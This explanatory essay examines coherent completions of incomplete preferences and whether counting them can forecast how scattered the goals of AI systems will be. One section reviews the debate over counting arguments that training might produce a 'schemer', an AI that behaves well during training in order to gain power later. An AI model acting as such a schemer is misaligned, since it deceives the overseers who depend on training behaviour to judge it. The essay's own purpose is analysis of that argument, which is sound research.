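# Why counting coherent completions may mismeasure the spread of consolidated AI goals

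## What is a coherent completion, and why count them?

An incomplete preference over a set of options leaves some pairs unranked without treating them as equally good. A coherent completion ranks all the options without cycles and keeps every comparison the incomplete preference already makes. Both ideas come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its wants and beliefs. They matter for artificial intelligence because an AI system may start with gaps or cycles in its preferences and may later come to act on one coherent ranking, a change called consolidation.

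From most starting points, consolidation could end in many different rankings. The number of possible rankings is the completion count. Turning this count into a degree of uncertainty requires knowing or assuming how probable each ranking is, which is most of the difficulty. The count alone is still a tempting gauge of how varied or unpredictable the goals of such systems will be, because three million possible rankings sound less manageable than three.

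### Preferences, rankings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Strict preference, written X ≻ Y, means that the agent considers X better than Y. Indifference, X ∼ Y, means that the agent considers them equally good. Weak preference, X ≽ Y, covers both cases and means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y.

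Such comparisons rank an agent's options from best to worst, possibly with ties, if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent). Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. When both conditions hold and the number of options is finite, we can give each option a number u so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. This assignment is a utility function. The simplest kind, an ordinal utility function, represents only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, −4 represent the same ranking of three options.

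No such function exists without both conditions. Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* why completeness is needed: real numbers are totally ordered, so they cannot represent a pair that the agent has not ranked. Cycles also rule out such a function. If the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, then u(X) would have to be greater than itself. When preferences are incomplete, a function can still satisfy a one-way rule: if the agent prefers X to Y, then u(X) > u(Y), but u(X) > u(Y) does not guarantee that the agent prefers X to Y. Many functions satisfy this rule, and they differ over the pairs the agent left unranked.

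Completeness has had few enthusiastic defenders. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) collects doubts about it from people who built utility theory, including von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 and Robert Aumann, who in 1962 thought it "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. Bales and colleagues add that an agent may be unable to rank all the possible outcomes of its actions consistently, because there are infinitely many of them and it can perform only finitely many computations in its lifetime. They have humans in mind, but their argument doesn't depend on the agent being human.

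### A gap is not a tie

Someone who prefers neither of two options may still not value them equally. The standard test is to make one option slightly better or worse and see whether the person then has a preference. Suppose a person has no preference between going bowling and having a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents, which makes the picnic slightly worse. If they had valued the two options exactly equally, they would now prefer bowling. Many people would still have no preference, and Bales and colleagues see no strong grounds for calling them irrational. They also give a graver case, in which the agent can save only one parent, the mother from a flood or the father from an avalanche, and free grief counselling is available only to the families of flood victims. The agent would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help them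 decide whom to save.

Both cases have the same structure. There is an option A, a slightly improved version A+, and a third option B. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. Under the definition Bales and colleagues adopt, two options are equal in value when neither is better than the other and every third option that is better or worse than one is likewise better or worse than the other. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are unranked rather than equal.

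Gaps also differ in what it would take to close them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that can be resolved in exactly one way, usually because the agent already has a full ranking but has not reflected enough to find it, from incompleteness that can be resolved in several ways. It also allows for gaps that no reflection will close, such as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Given the same list of comparisons, the completion count is the same whether the agent already has one full ranking, could settle on any of several, or will never reach one.

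### Completing the three-option example

The term "coherent completion" goes back to the philosopher Caspar Hare. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asked what an agent should do when its lack of preference survives a mild sweetening of the kind just described, and proposed looking at the complete rankings that fit the preferences the agent does have. For A+, A and B there are six strict orders, that is, orders without ties. Half of them put A above A+ and so contradict the agent's one settled comparison. Three remain:

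1. A+ ≻ A ≻ B
2. A+ ≻ B ≻ A
3. B ≻ A+ ≻ A

Kaivanto lists the same three. Bales and colleagues list five because they allow ties, so B can also be level with A+ or with A. Even in this small example, the count depends on a convention. The usual convention counts strict rankings and ignores how much the agent prefers one option to another. Kaivanto treats a completion as a utility function, of which there are infinitely many, and gets three by grouping the functions that put the options in the same order.

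Hare did not need to count completions. On the rule he calls prospectism, an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes) on at least one completion. In a plain choice among the three options, the agent may therefore take A+ or B, since each comes first in some completion, but not A.

His best-known case adds a gamble. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds A and which holds B, and a second toss decides which box gets an extra dollar. The agent sees only that the dollar went into the right-hand box. On every completion, A+ (A with the dollar) has more utility than A, and B+ (B with the dollar) has more than B. The right-hand box therefore has the higher expected utility on every completion, and prospectism requires the agent to take it. Bales and colleagues disagree. They reply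 that, however the first toss came out, the agent is choosing either between A+ and B or between B+ and A, and it has no preference in either pair, so either box should be permissible. Neither side asks which completion is most likely. Prospectism depends only on what holds on some completion or on all of them, so it doesn't require assigning probabilities to completions.

### Why a completion always exists

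Hare's proposal would be of little use if some incomplete preferences had no completion. The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn (1930) had ruled this out eighty years earlier in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*. A partial order is a relation that is transitive and free of cycles but may leave pairs unranked. Szpilrajn's theorem states that every partial order is part of some total order on the same options, which mathematicians call a linear extension. A linear extension is the same thing as a strict coherent completion.

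For a finite set, the proof fills in the missing rankings step by step. We take any unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y. By transitivity, x and everything above it must then rank above y and everything below it. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require y to have been above x already, and the pair was unranked. The result is a partial order with fewer gaps, and we repeat the step until there are none. Infinite sets need a form of the axiom of choice in place of the repetition, but the idea carries over. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checkable proof of a version for preferences that include ties.

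At each step of the recipe, we could instead have put y above x. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, state as part of their central lemma that for any unranked pair, some completion puts the first option above the second and another puts the second above the first. So all the completions agree only on the comparisons the agent began with. In the three-option example, all three rankings put A+ above A, while B's position relative to each of the others varies.

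An incomplete preference and the set of its completions contain the same information. We can list the completions from the preference, and recover the preference from the full list by keeping what all the completions have in common. The list therefore adds no information that could make one completion more probable than another.

### How fast the count grows

With n options and no comparisons, every order is a completion, so there are n! of them (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). That is 6 for three options, 120 for five, 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A single comparison cuts the number in half, because every order with X above Y has a counterpart with the two swapped. This is why the A+ example has three completions out of a possible six.

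Settling more comparisons reduces the number of completions much further. Suppose an agent has ranked five jobs among themselves and five cities among themselves, but has no view on how any job compares with any city. There are 252 ways to interleave the two lists, compared with more than three and a half million ways to order ten unranked options. If an agent instead has twenty options in ten ranked tiers of two, and leaves open only the order within each tier, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, completions, because each tier can be ordered in two ways.

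There can also be many completions that largely agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must choose one of five things, prefers the first to all the others, and has never ranked the remaining four. Her preferences have 24 completions, but all of them rank the first option highest and so lead to the same choice.

For less tidy preferences, finding the exact number is #P-complete (Banks, Garrabrant and colleagues, 2010, *Using TPA to count linear extensions*), which means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are easy to check. Drawing one completion at random, with each equally likely, is still feasible. The method in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (Huber, 2025) needs on average at most 2.75 n³ ln n operations for n options, or about 66,000 for twenty.

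### Preferences that run in a circle

Cyclic preferences need separate treatment because they break transitivity. They can arise even when an agent has a sensible reason for each preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The agent prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive. In the same way, it prefers the second box to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball.

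The usual objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument rests on assumptions, notably that there is always some sum she would pay for the next swap, however much she has already paid. Still, it gives a reason why an agent with cyclic preferences, or its designer, might want to remove the cycle.

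A cycle has no completion in the strict sense, because a ranking that kept A over B, B over C and C over A would have to put A above itself. At least one of the judgments must be dropped, and the count then depends on which departures are allowed. Of the six strict rankings of three options, A B C, B C A and C A B each keep two of the three judgments. The other three rankings each keep only one.

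The completion count of a cyclic preference depends on how we assume the agent will repair it. For this cycle, the count is three if the agent may give up any one judgment but no more, and six if it may give up any number. If it is sure of A over B and of B over C but holds C over A only weakly, it will presumably drop the weak judgment, which leaves a single ranking. The gap between these counts widens quickly as the cycle grows. For ten options in a ring, where the agent compares only neighbours, ten of the more than three and a half million possible rankings give up just one judgment.

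### From a count to a forecast

The inference from completion counts to the goals of AI systems runs as follows:

1. An AI system starts with preferences that are incomplete or cyclic, and later consolidates them into one coherent ranking.
2. Many coherent rankings are compatible with where it started.
3. Each of these rankings is equally likely to be the result.
4. Therefore the goals of consolidated AI systems will be widely scattered and hard to predict.

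The first step is a claim about how AI systems develop, and it needs its own evidence, especially because philosophers disagree about whether an agent with gaps has any reason to fill them. The second is arithmetic, at least for an incomplete preference. The third, the equal-weight assumption, is the one in dispute. It is also the easiest to overlook, because counting treats every item alike, which can make equal odds seem to follow. The number of completions does not determine their probabilities. Someone who lists the three completions of the A+ example can give them probabilities of one third each, as Kaivanto in effect does when giving each ranking one vote, or of 98, 1 and 1 per cent.

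A weighting assigns a probability to each possible completion, and equal weighting is one of infinitely many. The list of completions adds no information to the original comparisons, so any weighting, including the equal one, needs a justification from elsewhere. That justification might come from the revision path, which is the order and way in which the system settles its open or conflicting comparisons. Simpler rankings might be easier for the system to reach, or its training might have favored some rankings from the start.

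### Three measures of spread

"Widely scattered" is also vague. It could mean that an observer cannot predict where one system will end up, that two systems will probably end up in different places, or that those places are far apart. Each meaning has its own measure.

The effective number measures the observer's uncertainty as the number of equally likely outcomes that would leave the observer just as uncertain. It equals 2^H, where H, the entropy of the weighting in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the completions and p is the probability of each. For example, weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent on three completions give an entropy of 0.92 bits and an effective number of about 1.9.

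The agreement probability is the chance that two independent draws from the weighting give the same completion. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities, which with the same weights is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66.

Ranking distance, called Kendall's tau distance in statistics, is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. The distance between A+ ≻ A ≻ B and B ≻ A+ ≻ A is two, because they put A+ and B in opposite order, and also A and B. The average distance between two independent draws from a weighting measures how far apart two systems are likely to end up.

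The table applies all three measures to the A+ example under different weightings. The weights are in the same order as the numbered list of completions, so the second weight is for the ranking with B in the middle.

| Weights on the three completions | Completion count | Effective number | Agreement probability | Average ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
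| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

The effective number never exceeds the completion count, and the two are equal only when the weights are equal. The last two rows have the same effective number and the same agreement probability because neither measure depends on which ranking is the favourite. The average distance does, and it is smaller when the favourite is the ranking with B in the middle, because that ranking is one exchange away from each of the others.

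The distance between completions can also be small when there are many of them and they have equal weights. Two completions of the same preference can disagree only about pairs that the preference left unranked. The twenty options in ten tiers have 1,024 completions, but any two differ on at most ten of the 190 pairs, and two drawn at random with equal odds differ on an average of five.

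## Is there a reason to treat all completions as equally likely?

Someone who has only the list of completions has no obvious reason to favour any of them. This is the simplest defence of equal weighting, and Kaivanto uses it. Kaivanto argues that putting tight bounds on the probability of each ranking is problematic because we know so little about how an undecided agent would rank its options. That rules out methods that weight the rankings and leaves a vote in which each ranking counts once. In the A+ example, A+ comes first in two of the three completions and B in one. The Borda rule here gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. A+ gets five points, B three and A one, so the vote ranks A+ over B and B over A.

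Kaivanto was looking for a rule for making choices. The philosopher Martin Peterson had pointed out that Hare's prospectism lets an agent swap A+ for B, then B for A, and then pay to swap A for A+, which leaves it with its original option and less money. A vote prevents this by producing a single ranking, even if the votes have unequal weights. For example, if the ranking with B on top had 80 per cent of the votes and the other two had 10 per cent each, the agent would rank B above A+ and A+ above A, which would also prevent Peterson's sequence of trades.

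Kaivanto also argues, without assuming equal weights, that A+ has a better than even chance of beating B. The argument adapts a guessing game analysed by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Two slips of paper carry different numbers, and the player sees one at random and must guess whether it is the larger. The player draws a random threshold and guesses "larger" if the revealed number is above it. The guess is always right when the threshold falls between the two numbers and right half the time otherwise, so the player does better than even overall. In Kaivanto's version, A is the threshold. If B is below A, A+ certainly beats B, and if B is above A, Kaivanto gives A+ a chance of one half.

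In Cover's game, that probability of one half comes from the random pick between the slips. Nothing in the agent's preferences provides a similar random pick. If A+ is only slightly better than A, then a B that beats A will nearly always beat A+. Kaivanto's one half is also an assumption of equal odds, though a smaller one, and it needs its own justification.

### When equal odds do follow

A better defence starts from the utilities the agent will eventually assign. Suppose that, as far as we know, they are independent draws from one continuous distribution, like the heights of people picked at random from one population. Equal odds then follow in three steps:

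1. Ties have probability zero, so the draws always produce a strict ranking.
2. All the options stand in the same relation to the distribution, so each of the n! possible rankings has probability 1/n!.
3. We then take account of the comparisons the agent already makes. These eliminate every ranking that contradicts them and leave e completions, with a total probability of e/n!. Each completion now has probability (1/n!) ÷ (e/n!), which is 1/e.

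In the A+ example, three of the six rankings survive, with one third each.

The derivation has a geometric form. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, each assignment of utilities to n options is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The points that respect the agent's comparisons form a solid that Stanley (1986), in *Two Poset Polytopes*, calls the order polytope. Each completion takes up a volume of 1/n!, so a solid with e completions has volume e/n!, a result that *The numbers of edges of the order polytope and the chain polytope* (2015) credits to Stanley. In the A+ example, the solid is the half of a three-dimensional cube where u(A+) > u(A), and it consists of three pieces, each with volume 1/6. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) remarks that this is odd, since partial orders have no geometric structure of their own.

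The shape of the distribution makes no difference. A bell curve gives the same odds as a uniform distribution, because stretching or squeezing the scale of utilities leaves their order unchanged. The utilities don't have to be independent either, as long as all n! rankings are equally likely before we learn any comparisons. This condition is also necessary if completions are to be equally likely for every possible starting preference, since one such case is an agent with no comparisons at all. Assuming equal weights in every case therefore means assuming that the options are interchangeable until the agent's known comparisons distinguish them.

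### Options that resemble each other

Slightly improved options are not interchangeable with the rest. If each option's value is drawn independently, learning that A+ is better than A is evidence that A+ has a high value and A a low one. On a uniform scale from 0 to 1, the larger of two draws averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, which is why A+ beats B two times in three. But we know that a picnic is better with a cheaper tram fare because the two picnics are identical apart from ten cents, not because we compared two unrelated draws. We therefore learn nothing about how either picnic compares with bowling.

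Suppose the agent could come to value the picnic at the higher fare anywhere from ten dollars less than bowling to ten dollars more, with every amount in between equally likely. Bowling ranks between the two picnics only if the agent values it above the higher-fare picnic by less than ten cents. That is ten cents out of a twenty-dollar range, so this completion has a weight of about 0.5 per cent, whereas equal weighting would give it about 33 per cent. The completion that ranks bowling below both picnics has a weight of about 50 per cent, and the one that ranks it above both has a weight of about 49.5 per cent.

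The effect is smaller when A+ and A are less alike. The table assumes that the utilities of all three options follow the same bell curve, that B's utility is independent of the other two, and that the utilities of A+ and A have a correlation of ρ. The chance that B falls between A+ and A is then 1/2 − arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/π, and the other two completions split the remaining probability equally.

| Correlation between A+ and A | Chance that B is in the middle | Chance that A+ beats B | Effective number | Average ranking distance |
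|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 1.00 |

As A+ and A become more alike, the effective number of completions falls towards two because one completion is dropping out. The average distance rises because that completion lay between the other two. Equal weighting therefore overstates the spread as measured by the effective number and understates it as measured by the average distance.

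With longer lists the error can be much larger. Take the earlier agent with separate rankings of five jobs and five cities. Suppose its main open question is how much a career matters compared with where it lives, and the differences within each list are small by comparison. It will then probably rank all the jobs above all the cities, or the reverse. Those are two of the 252 completions, so equal weighting gives them a combined probability of less than one per cent.

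Independence alone doesn't justify equal odds either, because the options must also share a distribution. Suppose all three are drawn independently, but A+ and A always fall in the middle fifth of the scale while B can fall anywhere on it. B then lands between them only about 7 per cent of the time.

### Equal odds over what?

Without evidence that the options are interchangeable, the case for equal weights rests on the principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. But we can usually describe the possibilities in more than one way.

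We have no reason to expect the agent to settle the unranked pair A+ and B one way rather than the other, so the principle gives A+ a 1/2 chance of ranking above B. If we apply the principle to the three whole rankings instead, the chance is 2/3. If we also allow ties, as Bales and colleagues do, there are five completions, and A+ is strictly above B in three of them, so the chance is 3/5. The agent's preferences are the same in all three calculations.

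Choosing different weights doesn't satisfy the principle at both levels either. Only the first completion puts A above B, so even odds on that pair require giving it a weight of 1/2. The first two completions both put A+ above B, so even odds on that pair require their weights to sum to 1/2. That leaves the second completion with a weight of zero, even though the agent's preferences allow it.

If we treat all rankings as equally likely, the chances we get also depend on how finely we list the options. Suppose we list ten versions of the picnic, each with a fare one cent higher than the last, and compare them all with bowling. There are 11 completions, one for each place where bowling could fall. The cheapest picnic beats bowling in ten of them and the most expensive in one, so equal weights give them chances of 91 and 9 per cent, although their fares differ by only nine cents. If we had listed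 only those two picnics, the chances would have been 67 and 33 per cent.

The best-known example of this fault comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of drawing it give three answers:

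- We can pick two points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point, its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point lies on the far arc, so the answer is 1/3.
- We can pick a radius and a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
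- We can pick any point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within a circle of half the radius. That smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different thing, and "at random" doesn't specify which. The conflict between 2/3 and 1/2 for A+ and B has the same source. Bertrand's problem involves infinitely many chords, but the same kind of conflict can arise with a finite list, such as the list of picnics. The paradox disappears once we know how the chord is drawn. For example, if a spinner picks two points on the circle, the answer is 1/3.

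The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a repair to the principle of indifference, discussed in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). He would apply the principle only to whatever explains the other quantities in the problem. If a ranking results from something deeper, such as how much the agent cares about picnics, he would assign even odds to that and derive the odds on the rankings from it. This method gave the weights of 50, 0.5 and 49.5 per cent in the picnic example. It supports equal weights on completions only if nothing more basic explains which one an agent reaches, so it doesn't support them for a system that settles its preferences through reasoning or training.

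### The dispute over counting AI goals

Since 2023, AI safety researchers have argued about whether one can infer a probability from the number of goals an AI system could have while still performing well in training. Those goals are different from the completions of a starting preference, but the step from a count to a probability is the same.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether training might produce a "schemer", a system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. One reason to think it would is a counting argument. If developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting those coins. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these gives it a reason to play along for now. On this argument, training should be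 expected to produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on what he calls the strict counting argument, which treats training as if it drew evenly from all the individual models that score well. Training may favour some kinds of model over others. Carlsmith compares this with predicting where Bob will eat. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't predict much from the number of restaurants. If we don't know what he likes, we might spread our odds over cuisines instead of restaurants. This is the same choice as the one between pairs and rankings, and Carlsmith leaves it partly open because more restaurants also mean more variety within a cuisine.

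A large count can also be easy for training to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can at least halve the range of goals, a hundred steps of selection could cancel that advantage, and a large training run has far more. Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" counting argument that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

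Belrose and Pope reject both versions and offer a parody. A neural network that generalises must follow a fairly specific pattern on problems it has never been trained on, while one that has only memorised its training data can do anything on them. By the parody's reasoning, there are more ways to memorise, so training should produce networks that memorise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet networks trained on such problems do learn to add.

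Belrose and Pope answer the objection that the bad networks might be impossible to build by citing an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on unseen data. The resulting networks were near perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their internal settings were usually close to those of networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training didn't produce the bad networks, even though they were numerous and within reach.

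This decisively refutes the rule "more numerous, therefore more likely", but it is less clear whether it also counts against scheming. Carlsmith replied that a guess made in ignorance can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable. If Bob goes golfing in a city that has many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure but little about where he will eat. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay adds that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever it wanted, because doing so serves almost any goal. That reason doesn't apply to a network that memorises sums, so the rarity of such networks may tell us little about schemers.

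Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, we would give each resident roughly a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. Belrose and Pope point out that dice land on each face equally often because people design them to, but that doesn't explain why equal odds seem so compelling in the murder case. Some use of indifference seems hard to avoid when we have to bet on a single unknown fact.

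Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope's parody counts functions, meaning complete patterns of behaviour, even though training selects among networks. Many different networks can implement the same function, and simpler functions generally have more networks that implement them. A sound count therefore needs a prior over networks, which gives each network a probability before any training data. Such a count can predict that networks will generalise, and Hubinger thinks it can still give reason to worry about deception.

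This answers the parody, but only by giving up equal weights on outcomes. Two goals that equally belong on the list can now have very different probabilities, depending on how many networks implement each and how likely those networks are. Hubinger also conceded that nobody yet understands the space of real networks well enough to do the count effectively. Another commenter on the essay asked what counting still adds once the weights come from simplicity. The commenter noted that almost every guess at a coin's bias is wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

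A later critique, Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counts of possible minds to the creationist argument that a working protein could not arise by chance because so few sequences work. Evolution makes new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins behind red and green colour vision, for example, are about 96 per cent alike, so relatively few changes separate them. Developers likewise build new AI systems from earlier ones and from human data, so Gyges argues that the size of the whole space of possible minds is irrelevant.

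Gyges's main target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky has written that in a space of minds a million bits wide, a claim that some mind has a given property has 2^(1,000,000) chances to be true. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible. Completions are similar, since either option in an unranked pair comes out on top in some completion. A claim about what is possible becomes a forecast only when someone adds probabilities. Gyges reads phrases such as "vanishingly unlikely" as evidence that Yudkowsky is imagining a random draw. Defenders of the pessimistic view mostly deny that they need a random draw. When critics used Bertrand's chord to challenge counts of AI goals in 2026, a common answer was that friendly goals make up a tiny part of the space however we describe it.

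### Conclusions that survive a change of weights

The best reply to this line of criticism comes from a later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, who accepts that any such argument needs a measure (a way of assigning weights) but holds that AI systems end up wanting something other than what humans value on every measure that seems reasonable. If that is right, it doesn't matter that equal weighting is arbitrary. Similarly, Bertrand's three answers disagree, but all of them give the chord at least a one in five chance of being longer than the side.

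A small calculation supports the reply. Suppose a system's starting preference has 1,000 completions and its designers would be happy with exactly one. If all completions are equally likely, the system misses that one 99.9 per cent of the time. If consolidation instead always leads to the same completion, but we have no idea which, our probability that it is not the one the designers wanted is still 99.9 per cent. The same holds for any set of weights between these extremes, as long as we have no idea which completion gets which weight, because the expected weight on the one the designers wanted is then 1/1,000.

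The reply assumes that whatever consolidation favours has nothing to do with what the designers want. Designers choose the training data and rewards to create such a connection, and they often succeed. One example from the same discussion is that language models trained to follow instructions mostly in English also follow them in other languages. A pessimist therefore has to argue that training will fail to favour the intended goals, and the size of the space cannot settle that. The reply may also be circular, because "almost every reasonable measure" sounds like another count, this time of measures. A pessimist could avoid this by specifying a class of measures in advance and showing that the conclusion holds for every one of them.

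The argument that defended the claim about unfriendly goals doesn't work for the claim that goals will be scattered. In the same example, two systems have a one in a thousand chance of reaching the same completion if all completions are equally likely. If consolidation always leads to a single completion, they are certain to agree. This holds even if we don't know which completion it is, because shuffling the weights among the completions doesn't change the probability of agreement.

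Suppose there have been two murders in a town of a thousand people. For each murder, we might give every resident a one in a thousand chance of being the killer. It doesn't follow that the chance of one person having committed both is one in a thousand. That chance depends on how the murders came about, which we can't learn from the number of residents. Similarly, an observer may have no idea what goals any one AI system will end up with and still have good reason to expect all of them to end up with the same goals. The principle of indifference supports, at most, the observer's uncertainty about a single system, not a forecast that systems will differ from one another.

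The claims about spread that hold under every weighting only set upper limits. For example, the effective number of completions can never exceed the completion count. There is no comparable lower limit, because a weighting can put nearly all the weight on one completion. To infer a minimum spread from a count, we would need a limit on how unequal the weights can be, and we could get one only by knowing how the system settles its preferences.

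## How does the path of self-revision change the odds?

A system that tosses a fair coin at every step of its self-revision can still reach some completions more often than others, because completions that take more tosses are less likely. Which completions take more tosses depends on the order in which the system takes up its open comparisons. The A+ example is small enough to show this in full.

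### Fair coins and unequal odds

If we give equal weight to the three completions, A+ ≻ A ≻ B, A+ ≻ B ≻ A and B ≻ A+ ≻ A, then A+ has a 2/3 chance of ending above B.

Suppose instead that the system fills the ranks from the best down, choosing at random among the options that could come next. A+ has to rank above A, so only A+ or B can take first place, each with a chance of 1/2. If B is first, A+ must be second and A third. If A+ is first, A and B have equal chances of second place. The two completions that start with A+ therefore get a weight of 1/4 each, and the one that starts with B gets 1/2, so A+ ends above B half the time.

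A system that fills the ranks from the worst up is equally likely to put A or B last. If it puts B last, the ranking is A+ ≻ A ≻ B. If it puts A last, A+ and B are equally likely to come next. The three possible rankings now have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and A+ ends above B with a probability of 3/4. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, call filling the ranks from the best down repeated selection and filling them from the worst up repeated elimination.

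The system could also pick an unranked pair at random, settle it by a coin toss, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until no gaps remain. There are two pairs it could start with:

- If it starts with A+ and B, half the time it puts B on top, which settles everything. Otherwise it puts A+ above B and still has to toss for A and B. These are the same odds as filling from the top.
- If it starts with A and B, half the time it puts A above B, which settles everything. Otherwise it still has to toss for A+ and B. These are the same odds as filling from the bottom.

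The average of the two is 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so A+ ends above B with a probability of 5/8.

| Method | Weights on the three completions | Chance that A+ is above B | Effective number | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| From the best down | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| From the worst up | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| Random pair by coin toss | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 5/8 | 3.0 | 0.34 |

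These methods give different odds because the agent already preferred A+ to A. Without that preference, each method would give each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6. With it, A can't come first and A+ can't come last. Filling from the top therefore gives B and A+ equal chances of coming first, and filling from the bottom gives B and A equal chances of coming last.

Ragain and Ugander offer some evidence that rankings can usefully be modelled as a series of choices. They modelled sushi preferences, election ballots, car races and search results as repeated selection, with choice rules much richer than a coin toss. Their models predicted rankings they had not been fitted to better than two standard models did. Better prediction doesn't establish that voters actually fill in their ballots from the top, let alone that an AI system would work this way.

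### One unranked option among a hundred

With three options, the method affects which ranking is most likely more than it affects how spread out the results are, but this changes with longer lists. Suppose an agent has ranked 100 options from best to worst but has not ranked another option, B, against any of them. There are 101 completions, one for each place B could take.

If the system fills the ranks from the top, it chooses at each rank between B and the best of the other remaining options until it places B. B comes first with a probability of 1/2, second with 1/4, third with 1/8, and so on. It falls outside the top ten about once in a thousand times. The effective number of completions is about 4. Two such systems agree on B's rank with a probability of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., or about 1/3, compared with 1/101 under equal weights.

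Filling from the bottom reverses the pattern. B is last half the time, second to last a quarter of the time, and almost never near the top. Two systems that both fill from the bottom also agree on B's place about a third of the time. If one fills from the top and the other from the bottom, they put B an average of 98 places apart, and the chance that they agree on its place is about 2 in 10²⁹.

| Method | Effective number | Agreement probability | Average ranking distance |
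|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 101 | 0.01 | 34 |
| All systems fill from the top | 4 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| All systems fill from the bottom | 4 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Half fill from each end | 8 | 0.17 | 50 |
| Random pair by coin toss | 84 | 0.02 | 41 |
| Repeated halving | 96 | 0.01 | 34 |

Compared with what equal weights imply, two systems in the mixed population are about seventeen times as likely to agree, but they are also further apart on average.

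Some methods spread the results more evenly. In the last row, the system tosses a coin to decide whether B goes above or below the middle of the list, then keeps doing the same within the chosen half. It needs six or seven tosses to place B, and the results are close to evenly spread. Settling random pairs gives a moderately uneven spread, in which B takes first and last place about 5.6 per cent of the time each and the middle place 0.6 per cent of the time.

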